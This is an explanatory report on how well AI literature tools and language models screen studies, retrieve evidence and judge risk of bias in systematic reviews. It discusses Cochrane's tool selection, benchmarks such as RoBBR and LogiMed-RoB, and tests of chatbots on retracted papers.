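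Developers submitted 48 tools for CESAR, and Cochrane selected Laser AI and Nested Knowledge. Cochrane excluded tools that carry out several tasks without human oversight, and removed two of the nine finalists because they had no public evaluations. It says selection is not an endorsement. Before the study began, Cochrane staff scored how well the tools followed RAISE. Nested Knowledge scored 8 out of 10, Elicit 7, and DistillerSR, another review-management platform, 6. These scores are based on information the developers supplied and do not measure accuracy. Gartlehner discloses that RTI International, one of his two listed institutions, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He has no personal financial interest in either selected tool. Cochrane expected the results in the latter part of 2026.

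### Safeguards in published tests

Cochrane's advice assumes that reviewers can judge a tool from published evaluations, but many evaluations leave out the information needed to do so. Lai, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for systematic reviews were reported to perform well*, examined 229 studies that compared language models with a reference standard on tasks such as screening, data extraction and quality assessment. The studies, published up to December 2025, covered 440 tasks.

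Completeness of reporting averaged 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 0.30 for details of the model and 0.12 for information about a protocol. Nobody can repeat the test without the model's exact version and settings. If there is no protocol, a reader cannot tell whether the researchers reported only the prompts, models or measures that gave good results. Domain 5 of RoB 2 covers the same concern in trials.

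Researchers usually try several prompts and keep the best, so they should set aside separate trials or papers for testing and lock this test set before they start improving the prompt. The largest gap was that researchers did not report doing so in 99.8% of the tasks (all but one).

Testing several prompts on the same trials and reporting only the best score can overstate accuracy considerably. Suppose researchers try ten prompts on the same 50 trials, each prompt has a true accuracy of 60%, and the prompts' mistakes are unrelated. The best of the ten will score about 70% on average by luck alone. The gain would normally be smaller because prompts given to the same model tend to make similar mistakes, but a user who applied the winning prompt to new trials would still get a lower accuracy than the published one.

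Researchers may have taken these steps without reporting them. Lai and colleagues rated 60.6% of their assessments as low risk with an adapted QUADAS-2, so they did not consider most of the work poor in every respect. Some researchers, including Huang, Lai and colleagues, developed their risk-of-bias prompts on separate trials.

Researchers claimed that a model was ready for practical use in 47.5% of the tasks, nearly always with qualifications, and that it outperformed a comparator in 64.8%. Lai and Long Ge, the study's senior author, also ran one of the first tests of language models on risk of bias. They and their colleagues want better reporting and clearer safeguards before anyone recommends these models for routine use in systematic reviews.

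## Can finding papers be separated from judging them?

The evidence indicates that different components can find papers and judge them, and that a system can be good at one task and poor at the other. But improving one can affect the other, because a model can judge only the text it receives. In tests on trial reports, better retrieval made models' judgements more accurate, though the models still made many mistakes when they had the right text.

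### Different components for each task

Several systems already split the work between models. otto-SR, a research system that automates much of a systematic review, screens papers with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and extracts data with o3-mini, according to UBC Wiki. Its developers had not released it publicly as of 2026. ROBOTO2 uses separate models to pick paragraphs and to answer questions, so users can change the language model without changing the search.

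People can also find the relevant text and have a model judge it. *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a reviewer selects the passage of a trial report that bears on a risk-of-bias domain, and a language model called TRoB-1 returns a RoB 1 rating with a supporting quotation. One clinician who used this workflow on 24 trials spent 330 minutes choosing passages and 52 minutes checking the model's answers, which suggests that much of the work of appraisal is finding the relevant text.

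### Screening compared with appraisal

Researchers have studied automating screening far more than automating appraisal. Li and colleagues cite a scoping review in which most research on automating systematic reviews dealt with screening and only 7.3% dealt with risk of bias.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* tests otto-SR on both tasks. On 32,357 records from five reviews, it kept 96.7% of the studies that belonged in the reviews and rejected 97.9% of the rest. Human researchers kept 81.7% and rejected 98.1%. otto-SR's risk-of-bias ratings agreed with the reference ratings with a Gwet's AC2 of 0.98 on RoB 2, 0.74 on QUADAS-2 and 0.95 on the Newcastle-Ottawa scale, a tool for observational studies.

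The AC2 of 0.98 for otto-SR on RoB 2 looks far better than the results of other tests, but AC2 can be high when κ is low, as in the environmental health test of GPT-5-mini. The developers of otto-SR also compared it directly with people on screening and data extraction, but not on risk of bias. The 0.98 therefore does not show that otto-SR appraises studies as well as it screens them.

*Large Language Model-Assisted Systematic Review* reports how well GPT-4o found and judged studies for 12 Cochrane reviews of drug treatments. In screening, GPT-4o found 89.4% of the relevant abstracts, and 49.2% of the abstracts it kept were relevant. Its accuracy in judging risk of bias ranged from 87.3% for random sequence generation to 41.8% for selective reporting. GPT-4o was therefore about as good at judging random sequence generation as at finding relevant abstracts, but very poor at judging selective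 reporting.

Such figures do not measure how much harder appraisal is, because a search returns many papers that are easy to reject. Suppose a search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 50 belong in the review. A model with otto-SR's accuracy would keep 48 of the 50 and about 209 others. It would reject 98% of the irrelevant abstracts, but four out of five of the abstracts it kept would be irrelevant.

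*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* shows this effect on a large scale. The researchers ran the best combinations of model and prompt on 119,695 search results from 23 Cochrane reviews. The combinations found 76% to 100% of the relevant studies, but only 0.4% to 9.6% of the results they kept were relevant. Screening can tolerate these irrelevant results because people then read the full papers and discard those that do not fit. A wrong risk-of-bias rating, however, usually goes straight into the review's conclusions unless a second reviewer catches it.

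Models also agree with each other more often when they screen papers than when they judge them. In *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all gave the same answer on about four in five abstracts. Woelfle and colleagues combined nine model ratings, which were unanimous on only 26% of the items in a reporting checklist. Nine ratings are less likely to all agree than three on any task, so this comparison exaggerates the difference.

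*Measuring Risk of Bias in Biomedical Reports* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares finding and judging more directly. Its benchmark, RoBBR, draws on more than 500 biomedical papers and tests separately whether models can find the sentences that support a reviewer's judgement about bias and whether they can choose the right judgement.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the supporting sentences | 47.5 | 39.2 |
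| Choosing the right judgement | 47.2 | 59.9 |

GPT-4o was better at finding and Claude was better at judging, so a buyer who chose a model for its retrieval would have got the one that was worse at judging. The two tied on another task, rating the level of risk. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at all these tasks, but the result shows that skill at finding does not guarantee skill at judging.

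### Changing what the model reads

If finding and judging were independent, giving a model better passages would not change its judgements. Chintalapati and colleagues varied the passages when they tested ROBOTO2. Their data cover 521 reports of trials in children, but they tested on only the 245 that raters with graduate training in health or medicine had assessed by hand with Cochrane's RoB 2 spreadsheet. They excluded the other 276 because two of the raters had assessed them with ROBOTO2's help.

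For each signalling question, a model received a passage that the raters had marked as evidence, the paragraphs that the software ranked closest to the question, or the full paper. The table gives F1 scores, with "probably yes" counted as "yes" and "probably no" as "no".

| Model | Marked passage | 1 retrieved paragraph | 3 retrieved paragraphs | 5 retrieved paragraphs | Full paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
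| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.53 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Claude seems to have done slightly better with five paragraphs picked by software than with the passage marked by an expert. But the marked-passage scores cover only the 442 of 4,403 questions for which the raters had marked a passage. Of these, 197 were about randomisation and only 11 about selection of the reported result. We therefore can't infer from these scores how well a model would do on all the questions if it were always given the right passage. Even for the 442, the marked passage may have been incomplete, since Chintalapati and colleagues think other parts of the papers also contained relevant information.

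The other columns appear to cover the full set of questions, so they are easier to compare. Llama, GPT-4o and Claude each scored 0.11 or 0.12 higher with the full paper than with a single paragraph, but GPT-3.5 got worse as it received more paragraphs.

Claude's overall score of 0.71 with the full paper is lower than its score in each of the five domains, which ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. An ordinary average over the questions could not be lower than all of its parts, and the discrepancy is unexplained. Chintalapati and colleagues also report a second average, on which Claude scored 0.75 with the marked passage, 0.73 to 0.80 with retrieved paragraphs and 0.82 with the full paper. On both averages, scores were highest with the full paper and lowest with a single paragraph, so the main finding holds whichever average is right.

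The software often failed to find the passage that an expert had marked. Searching by meaning ranked that passage among the top three paragraphs 45.5% of the time and among the top ten 67.8% of the time. Keyword search did worse, at 27.2% and 53.3%. Claude still scored almost as well with three paragraphs as with the full paper, perhaps because papers often repeat the important facts.

When a model fails to find the relevant text, it can also look as if it has misjudged the study. The strongest models answered "no information" too often. Averaged over the set-ups, only 37% of GPT-4o's "no information" answers and 42% of Claude's matched the human answer. If a model has seen only one paragraph, "no information" may be correct for that paragraph but wrong for the whole paper.

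People who used ROBOTO2 seem to have been happier with its search than with its answers. They voted on fewer than one in five of the retrieved passages, but 78% of those votes were positive. They kept only 57.6% of the model's answers to the signalling questions. On its own, the system would have rated 101 of the 276 trials high risk, compared with 47 when people made the final decisions. Its answers came from GPT-3.5, which rarely answered "no information", so missing text is unlikely to be the main reason for these harsh ratings.

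Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of retrieval by changing only the sentences they gave the judging model. The model scored 31.5 with sentences from one retrieval method, 40.3 with those from another and 46.1 with the correct sentences. Better retrieval improved the model's judgements, but even with the correct sentences it scored less than half the possible marks.

In another experiment, highlighting the correct sentences in the full paper raised models' scores by only 1.6 to 4.2 points compared with the full paper alone. Trouble locating the right sentences therefore seems to explain little of a model's poor judgement when it has the whole paper.

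### Changing the judge

Li and colleagues did the reverse by giving two models the same passages, so any difference in the ratings came from the models. Two clinicians independently chose the passages for 161 ratings of 24 trials. The models were Google's Gemma 2, a small general model, and TRoB-1, a version of Gemma 2 trained further on 4,321 risk-of-bias ratings from published reviews.

| Rater | Passages chosen by clinician 1 | Passages chosen by clinician 2 |
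|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 60.2% | 52.2% |
| TRoB-1 | 73.9% | 73.3% |
| TRoB-1, corrected by the clinician | 82.0% | 84.5% |

Training improved the ratings without any change in retrieval. Some of the gain came from learning the answer format, because Gemma 2 gave 25 invalid answers with the second clinician's passages and the researchers counted those answers as wrong. Its valid answers were right about 61% or 62% of the time with either set of passages.

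TRoB-1's ratings were still weak. Since 110 of the 161 reference ratings were "low risk", a program that always answered "low" would have been right 68% of the time. The two clinicians often chose different passages, which changed some of TRoB-1's ratings but barely affected its overall accuracy. Li and colleagues also point out that a reviewer's chosen passage may lack information found elsewhere in the report.

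### Judging during the search

Reviewers have to judge study design before formal appraisal begins. Many systematic reviews accept only randomised trials, so whoever screens the papers has to decide whether each study was randomised. The 1948 trial of blood-thinning drugs, for example, allocated patients by date, which is not random. A reviewer could exclude the trial during screening on that judgement, or include it and use the same judgement to answer "no" to RoB 2's question about whether the order of allocation was random.

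A search tool also influences the appraisal because it determines which studies reach the model or reviewer. For example, the four invented trials of a back pain tablet gave a pooled benefit of 1.3 points, with 40% of the weight on trial A, the only one at high risk of bias.

Suppose a tool returns only trial A (200 participants, a benefit of 1.6 points) and trial B (100 participants, 1.2 points). The pooled benefit rises to (200 × 1.6 + 100 × 1.2) ÷ 300, or about 1.5 points, and trial A now carries 67% of the weight. A careful reviewer who saw only these two trials would probably rate the evidence down for risk of bias, although the reviewers who saw all four did not. Their grades could differ even if they all applied GRADE perfectly, because the first reviewer did not know about trials C and D.

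More complete searches can also change a review's conclusions. When researchers used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. Some of the extra studies may have appeared after the original searches. With the new data, which two people checked, the pooled effect became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in another.

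### Ranking by relevance or by quality

Most search tools rank papers mainly by how well they match the question, so a flawed trial can rank above a sound one if the flawed trial's abstract uses wording closer to the user's. This matters most when a tool passes only the top few results to a language model, because the model then can't assess the lower-ranked papers.

Ranking papers by quality would require judging them first. A tool could rate every trial in its database in advance, but one score per paper would not be enough, because risk of bias can differ between results from the same trial, as in the massage example. Ranking the trial properly would therefore depend on which outcome the user cared about.

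Language models may also favour relevance over quality when they use search results. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave models two web passages with opposite answers to a question, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and several open models, including Llama 2. They counted a passage as convincing if models usually gave its answer when it appeared alongside opposing passages.

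The most convincing passages closely matched the question. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question made a passage win substantially more often. Adding scientific references either made no difference or made the passage less convincing.

This finding is about persuasion more than study quality. References do not make a study reliable. The models also saw the passages without web addresses or publication dates, which a person might have used to judge them, and Wan and colleagues told the models to rely only on the supplied text. The models date from 2023, so current ones may behave differently.

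They also found that when models scored each passage from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was, the scores had little relation to which passages the models followed. A tool could therefore display sensible quality ratings and still base its answer on something else. To check, a tester would have to change the quality of a study and see whether the tool's conclusion changed.

*From Evidence to Belief* (2025) examined how evidence affects models' confidence in their answers. Models were confident when the evidence helped them reach the correct answer. Conflicting evidence tended to lower their confidence, but the change was not statistically significant. The tests included general science and trivia questions, where a model that already knows the answer may be right to ignore conflicting evidence. In a systematic review, however, conflicting trials can both be informative, so a model should become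 less certain unless it can explain the conflict.

### Searching again during appraisal

Reviewers often have to search again while appraising a study, for example to find a protocol or a register entry for an unpublished trial. RoB 2's guidance also allows a reviewer to consider other trials by the same team. If those clearly used a non-random sequence, the reviewer may reasonably assume that the trial being appraised did too. ROBOTO2's prompt includes this advice, but the language model can't follow it because it receives text from only one paper.

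The models tested by Nyrhi and colleagues failed to retrieve public protocols even when prompted to. Li and colleagues left selective reporting out of TRoB-1's task because judging it reliably requires comparing the trial report with protocols and registers. They add that even in Cochrane reviews, most judgements in this domain have turned out to be wrong. GPT-4o's low accuracy on selective reporting may therefore reflect missing documents and unreliable reference ratings as well as poor judgement.

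Deciding what to look for is part of judging a study. For example, a reviewer who notices that a trial measured pain on three scales but reports only one will look for the protocol, which a model would have no reason to do if it missed the discrepancy. Better judgement could therefore improve retrieval, at least in systems that choose their own searches, but neither RoBBR nor the tests of ROBOTO2 and TRoB-1 measured this.

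### Retracted papers in AI answers

Judging a paper can depend on finding information outside it, and retractions are the clearest example. A journal retracts a paper when it no longer considers the work reliable, but copies of the original text may carry no warning. A model that reads such a copy may wrongly judge the paper reliable because its methods seem sound and its results clear.

Mike Thelwall of the University of Sheffield and colleagues asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised other serious concerns, submitting each paper 30 times. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. ChatGPT rated some of the retracted papers as high quality.

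The researchers also asked ChatGPT whether specific claims from retracted papers were true. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* reports that it called the claims likely true, partly true or consistent with research almost two-thirds of the time, and false in only 1% of cases. Some of the claims may be true, since a retraction does not disprove everything in a paper, but readers would still need to know that the paper had been retracted and was no longer reliable evidence.

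Asking a chatbot about retractions does not work reliably either. Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of 132 papers, including 50 retracted and 50 intact papers by Joachim Boldt, a researcher with a record number of retractions. Retraction Watch reports that the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers on average. They wrongly labeled almost 18% of Boldt's intact papers as retracted, compared with about 4.5% of papers by other researchers called J. Boldt. The chatbots may have relied partly on the author's reputation rather than each paper's status.

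In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools between June and September 2025. They chose the ten most cited retracted papers ever and five recent retractions. For each paper, they asked the tools for an overview of its topic, a list of relevant articles and a summary of the paper, then asked whether and why it had been retracted.

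| Tool | All five answers correct (of 15 papers) | Retracted paper in topic overview without warning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Claude | 7 | 6 |
| ChatGPT 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Gemini | 6 | 3 |
| Perplexity | 5 | 6 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 4 | 2 |
| Consensus | 0 | 6 |
| ScienceOS | 0 | 6 |
| SciSpace | 0 | 8 |

The three tools designed for research did worst. Labenbacher and colleagues suggest that some of these tools use databases that their makers do not regularly update with new retractions. The sample is small, and the results cover only the free versions available at the time. A tool could also avoid an error in a topic overview by failing to find the retracted paper, so a low figure in the last column does not prove that the tool checked for retractions.

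Two accounts of what seems to be the same earlier test give very different figures. Labenbacher and colleagues report that ChatGPT used retracted cancer papers without a warning in more than 70% of prompts. According to a copy of an MIT Technology Review article in the AI Incident Database, GPT-4o's answers referenced retracted papers in five of 21 cases and advised caution in three.

Tools differ in how they handle retracted papers. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, the librarian Aaron Tay tried several tools on a well-known example. Elicit's Find paper mode and Ai2 ScholarQA flagged the retraction. Scite's assistant, SciSpace, Undermind and Primo Research Assistant summarised the paper without mentioning it. Scopus AI removed the paper from its results. Removing it protects a casual reader, but a reviewer may need to know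 the paper exists, for example to check whether an older review relied on it.

Software can solve much of this problem without a better language model. It can look up each paper's identifier in a database of retractions before an answer reaches the user, as Covidence's alerts and INSPECT-AI already do in different ways. The lookup will miss flawed papers that nobody has retracted, and those still need appraisal.

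### How far better retrieval can improve appraisal

Better retrieval within a paper would probably bring modest gains. In the ROBOTO2 test, giving Claude the full paper instead of three paragraphs raised its score from 0.65 to 0.71, closing about a sixth of the gap to a perfect score. In RoBBR, replacing the better retrieval method with the correct sentences closed about a tenth of the gap. Lai, Lin and Liu traced about a quarter of their model's disagreements with Cochrane to differences in the facts taken from the paper. These figures measure different things, but in each case retrieval doesn't explain most of the shortfall.

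Some of the rest comes from disagreement between human raters. Two of ROBOTO2's raters assessed the same 20 papers, and their κ was only 0.40. But models also misread evidence they have. In the MedEvidence test, the best model got more than a third of the questions wrong even though it had the studies. Huang, Tang and colleagues also found that models gave wrong risk-of-bias ratings despite having good evidence.

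Retrieval could help more when the necessary information lies outside the paper. Even a skilled reader can't detect a retraction, an unpublished trial or a change from the registered plan from the trial report alone. An AI literature tool that automatically searched registers and retraction databases would help both people and models judge these problems. It would help less with questions such as whether missing data probably depended on how patients felt, because the reader must infer the answer from facts already in the report.

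The value of better retrieval also depends on how well the model judges. Suppose a tool finds the right passage 80% of the time, and a model judges correctly 60% of the time with the passage and 40% without it. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 56%, and perfect retrieval would raise it to 60%, a gain of four points. If a better model judged correctly 95% of the time with the passage and still 40% without it, perfect retrieval would raise accuracy from 84% to 95%, a gain of eleven points. RoBBR and ROBOTO2 tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they may understate how much current models would gain from better retrieval.

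## Does judging studies require general reasoning ability?

A narrow program can do much of the appraisal, because many of the questions are only about what a paper reports, and fixed rules turn the answers into a rating. Other questions require medical knowledge and reasoning about causes, which such a program lacks unless people supply them. It is still unclear how much better the more capable models are at these harder questions, partly because human reviewers often disagree on them.

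General reasoning ability means being able to work through unfamiliar problems in many subjects. If judging studies requires it, AI literature tools will need large general models and should improve as those models do. If not, a small program that people can easily inspect might be enough.

### Extraction plus rules

RobotReviewer was rating risk of bias in 2016, years before ChatGPT. It used a support vector machine, a statistical method that can learn which words tend to appear in papers with each rating. According to Huang, Tang and colleagues, its data covered 12,808 trials, and it could rate several RoB 1 domains and pick out supporting text. Such a program doesn't need to understand trials. If the phrase "sealed opaque envelopes" usually appears in papers that reviewers rated low risk for hiding the allocation, it can learn to give other papers with that phrase the same rating.

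Extra training can also make an old language model very accurate on simple items. In *Use of artificial intelligence to support the assessment of the methodological quality*, Marques-Cruz, Pinto and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 100 systematic reviews with a checklist of 27 yes-or-no items. They had fine-tuned (further trained) three of the models on 300 reviews that people had rated by hand. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did best, with an accuracy of 96.5% and a κ of 0.90. Its accuracy was above 80% on every item, and when it rated the same reviews 60 times, its answers to 18 of the 27 items never changed.

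GPT-3.5 is far less capable than current models, and without fine-tuning it did much worse than people on the PRISMA checklist in Woelfle and colleagues' test. But Marques-Cruz and colleagues used a checklist called Reported Methodological Quality, which covers systematic reviews rather than trials. Their result is good evidence that a narrow model can check what a review reports, though we can infer little from it about whether one could judge if missing patients had biased a trial.

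Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2025), in *Automated Risk-of-Bias Assessment of Randomized Controlled Trials*, used software to write the prompts, without changing the models. For each RoB 1 domain, one model rated example passages, and a second model reviewed the results and suggested changes to the prompt. The software repeated this many times and kept the most successful prompts. It needed only 30 examples per domain. In September and October 2025, they tested the prompts on 100 trials from ten meta-analyses, using one pair of models that anyone can download and one commercial pair.

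| RoB 1 domain | κ, Mistral Small 3.1 with GPT-oss-20b | κ, GPT-5 Nano with GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Allocation concealment | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Incomplete outcome data | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Agreement was best on how the researchers generated the random sequence, which a paper usually states in a sentence. It was close to chance on incomplete outcome data, where a reader has to work out how the missing data affected the result. Both pairs gave a low-risk rating to fewer than one in five of the trials that reviewers had rated low risk in that domain. For selective reporting, the downloadable pair's κ was slightly below zero, but that domain is a poor test because the models had no protocols and 89% of the trials had the same rating.

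Li, Mathrani and Susnjak also compared their automatic prompts with three handwritten ones, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report improvements of 30% to 40% on random sequence generation and selective reporting, and similar results elsewhere. Two of the handwritten prompts allowed the answers "probably yes" and "probably no". The researchers counted these as "unclear", which may have put those prompts at a disadvantage. Lai, Ge and colleagues, who wrote one of the two, had scored every answer as either low or high risk.

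### Questions that need outside knowledge

Cochrane's full guidance to RoB 2 (2019) includes a case that would be hard for a program that only matches words. A trial compared lung infections after open and minimally invasive surgery for oesophageal cancer. Under the protocol, surgeons were supposed to ventilate only one lung in both types of operation, but they usually ventilated both lungs in the minimally invasive group. Patients who had open surgery were also more likely to receive an epidural for pain.

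To see the problem, a reader has to know that one-lung ventilation is thought to cause breathing complications, and that people with epidurals move around less and so get more chest infections. Either could make open surgery look worse than it is. The reader also has to consider why the surgeons departed from the plan. If they did so because they thought one method was safer, the departure arose from the trial context and could bias the result.

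Some protocols also leave gaps that a reviewer has to fill. A cancer trial's protocol, for example, may not specify which drug patients should receive if their disease gets worse. The reviewer then has to decide whether switching drugs was part of the intended treatment or a departure from it.

How much a flaw matters can also depend on the outcome. Cochrane cites a large study in which trials without clear double blinding exaggerated effects on subjective outcomes by 23%, measured as odds ratios. Other research found little sign of this bias for deaths and other objective outcomes. A rule could treat subjective and objective outcomes differently, but a person or program would still have to classify each outcome.

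People can supply some of this knowledge in advance. Cochrane advises reviewers, when planning a review, to list other treatments that might affect the outcome, drawing on their own expertise, the literature and health professionals. A narrow program could then search every paper for the listed treatments, such as one-lung ventilation, but it would miss anything not on the list. GRADErater and Guyatt's instrument similarly use software to apply rules to judgements that people have made or checked.

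### LogiMed-RoB

LogiMed-RoB, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether models follow the reasoning that RoB 2 prescribes. It contains 14,820 questions about 860 trials. For 201 of these trials, it has 626 published RoB 2 assessments, each covering one result and all 22 signalling questions. The rest have RoB 1 ratings along with the sentences that reviewers cited as evidence. The researchers ran ten models once each and used four measures:

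- Atomic consistency covers the ten signalling questions that apply only after certain earlier answers. A model should answer "not applicable" when its own earlier answers rule a question out, and only then.
- Domain consistency is how often a model's rating for a domain matches the rating that the flowchart gives for the model's own answers.
- Aggregation consistency is how often a model that receives five domain ratings gives the worst of them as the overall rating.
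- Evidential faithfulness uses the RoB 1 trials. A model picks the sentences that bear on a domain and rates the risk, and the researchers compare both with the reviewers' choices.

The first three measures check a model's output only against the rules and the model's own answers. An assessment counts as consistent end to end if it has no errors on any of the three. For eight of the models, the researchers also checked how often the domain ratings matched those of the published reviews. They checked both the models' direct ratings and the ratings produced by running the flowcharts as computer code on the models' answers.

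| Model | Atomic consistency | Domain consistency | Consistent end to end | Direct ratings that match reviewers' | Ratings from code that match reviewers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 45.1% | 67.9% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 38.4% | 64.2% | 69.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 29.9% | 61.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 23.8% | 55.4% | 55.5% |
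| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 18.9% | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.0% | 72.6% | 11.6% | Not given | Not given |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.4% | 1.4% | 34.9% | 58.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0% | 61.5% | 1.3% | 46.4% | 66.6% |
| Baichuan M2 | 85.9% | 56.9% | 0.8% | Not given | Not given |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 0.0% | 36.8% | 57.7% |

Huang and colleagues call Gemini 3.1 Pro's fall from 98.9% to 45.1% a "catastrophic" compounding of errors. They conclude that high accuracy can hide serious flaws in a model's reasoning.

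### Why the end-to-end scores are so low

Most of the fall comes from requiring all five domain ratings to be consistent with the model's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's individual domain ratings were consistent 87.6% of the time. If its errors in the five domains were independent, all five ratings would be consistent in 0.876⁵ = 52% of assessments. Its actual scores ranged from 58.5% in domain 2 to 99.1% in domain 5, and multiplying the five scores gives 47%, the same as the observed figure. There is therefore no sign that a mistake in one domain led to mistakes in others.

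Domain 2 (deviations from the intended treatment) accounts for most of the shortfall. If consistency in that domain were perfect and the other scores stayed the same, the product would be 81%.

Errors in the benchmark may partly explain the low scores in domain 2. In Huang and colleagues' example of a model error, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that participants and carers knew the treatment, that no deviations arose because of the trial, and that the analysis was appropriate, then rated the domain low risk. Huang and colleagues say that the flowchart gives "some concerns" for these answers. But the massage trial had equivalent answers, and its correct rating was low risk. Cochrane's training material also rates the domain low risk when both of its parts, deviations and analysis, are low risk.

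It is hard to tell how many scores this affects. In domain 2, Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings matched the reviewers' 67.5% of the time when code produced them and 56.1% when the model gave them directly. The higher agreement suggests that the coded rule isn't simply wrong, but reviewers sometimes make the same mistake, as D'Souza and colleagues did, and a wrong rule would then agree with them.

The examples for the other two measures are debatable as well. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered "no information" when asked whether there was evidence that missing data had not biased the result. It then considered the next question, whether the missing data could depend on the outcome, which the benchmark required it to mark "not applicable". But a reader who finds no information has no reason to rule out bias, so it makes sense to consider that question.

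In the other example, four domains had "some concerns" and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the result high risk overall. The benchmark counts this as an error because no single domain was high risk, but Higgins and colleagues allow that rating when several concerns add up. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 100% on aggregation, so they never rated a result high risk for this reason.

### Consistency is not correctness

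A program could score 100% on the first three measures without reading any papers. It would give every trial the same favourable answers, enter "not applicable" for the questions those answers ruled out, and rate everything low risk.

By contrast, only 1.3% of Llama 4 Maverick's assessments were consistent end to end, but the ratings that the code derived from its answers matched the reviewers' ratings 66.6% of the time. That is about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 11 percentage points higher than GPT 5.1. Llama was bad at skipping questions and applying flowcharts, but its answers to the signalling questions were evidently about as useful as Claude's.

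Running the flowcharts in code raised accuracy by 20 to 24 points for Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained about three points, and GPT 5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 gained less than half a point. Llama 4 Maverick came within about four points of Gemini 3.1 Pro this way, so running the flowcharts in code can partly make up for a less capable model. Huang and colleagues' published prompts explain each signalling question but do not include the flowcharts, so the weaker models may not have recalled them reliably. Huang, Lai and colleagues also got better ratings from Claude 3.5 Sonnet when they applied the flowcharts in a spreadsheet.

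The size of these gains is uncertain because figures in the paper conflict. Gemini 3.1 Pro's domain consistency implies that its direct ratings differed from the rule-derived ones in about 12% of cases. Another table shows that only one of the two ratings was right in 29% of cases. Both figures can't be true of the same ratings, because the two ratings must differ whenever only one is right. The claim that strong models often reach the right rating for the wrong reasons depends on the 29% figure, so it needs checking.

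### "Blind guesses" and failures of reasoning

For the RoB 1 trials, Huang and colleagues call a correct rating a "blind guess" if the model's sentences overlap too little with the reviewers'. By this measure, 32% to 48% of all the models' answers were blind guesses.

Overlap is the number of sentences that both the model and the reviewers chose, divided by the number that either chose. A correct rating counts as a blind guess if the overlap is below 0.8. For example, if the reviewers marked two sentences and the model picked both plus one more, the overlap is 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67, which is too low. When the reviewers marked fewer than four sentences, only an exact match reaches 0.8.

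The result therefore depends heavily on the threshold. For the same answers, Gemini 3 Flash's rate of blind guesses was 3.1% with a threshold of 0.1 and 46.5% with a threshold of 0.9. In more than 90% of the cases counted as blind guesses at a threshold of 0.8, it had chosen at least one of the reviewers' sentences.

Even a complete mismatch with the reference evidence does not prove that a model guessed. In the researchers' own example, the question was whether missing data had biased a trial of treatments for a blistering skin disease. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose two sentences saying that the trial team had filled in missing data and which participants it had analysed. The reference sentence was about how many patients the team had decided to recruit. The benchmark classes Gemini's correct rating as a blind guess, even though Gemini's sentences were more relevant than the reference sentence.

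The benchmark also measures the reverse problem, where a model finds nearly the same sentences as the reviewers but gives a different rating. When the sentences nearly matched, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a different rating 19% of the time and Baichuan M2 did so 40% of the time, with most models between 22% and 28%. Some of these disagreements look like poor judgement by the model. In a trial of the diabetes drug vildagliptin, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reviewers both picked a sentence stating that everyone knew who was taking the drug, but Gemini rated the risk from this as high and the reviewers rated it as low. The reviewers were probably right, because the trial measured cells and a protein in the blood, which patients' expectations would hardly affect. A reader has to know something about those measurements to see this.

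Other differences may come from the reviewers, since RoB 1 ratings vary a lot between teams. The accuracy figures are also less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. In a further experiment by Huang and colleagues, one model's RoB 1 ratings were right 64.2% of the time. Their published percentages imply that reviewers rated 751 of the 1,048 items low risk, so always answering "low" would have been right 72% of the time.

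The same experiment tested whether better evidence would help. When the model received only the sentences that reviewers had cited, its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 61.4%. The researchers suggest that this happened because the sentences lacked context from the rest of the passage. The drop is small and comes from a single run, but it fits the findings from RoBBR, where models also made many wrong judgements when given the correct sentences.

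### Do more capable models judge better?

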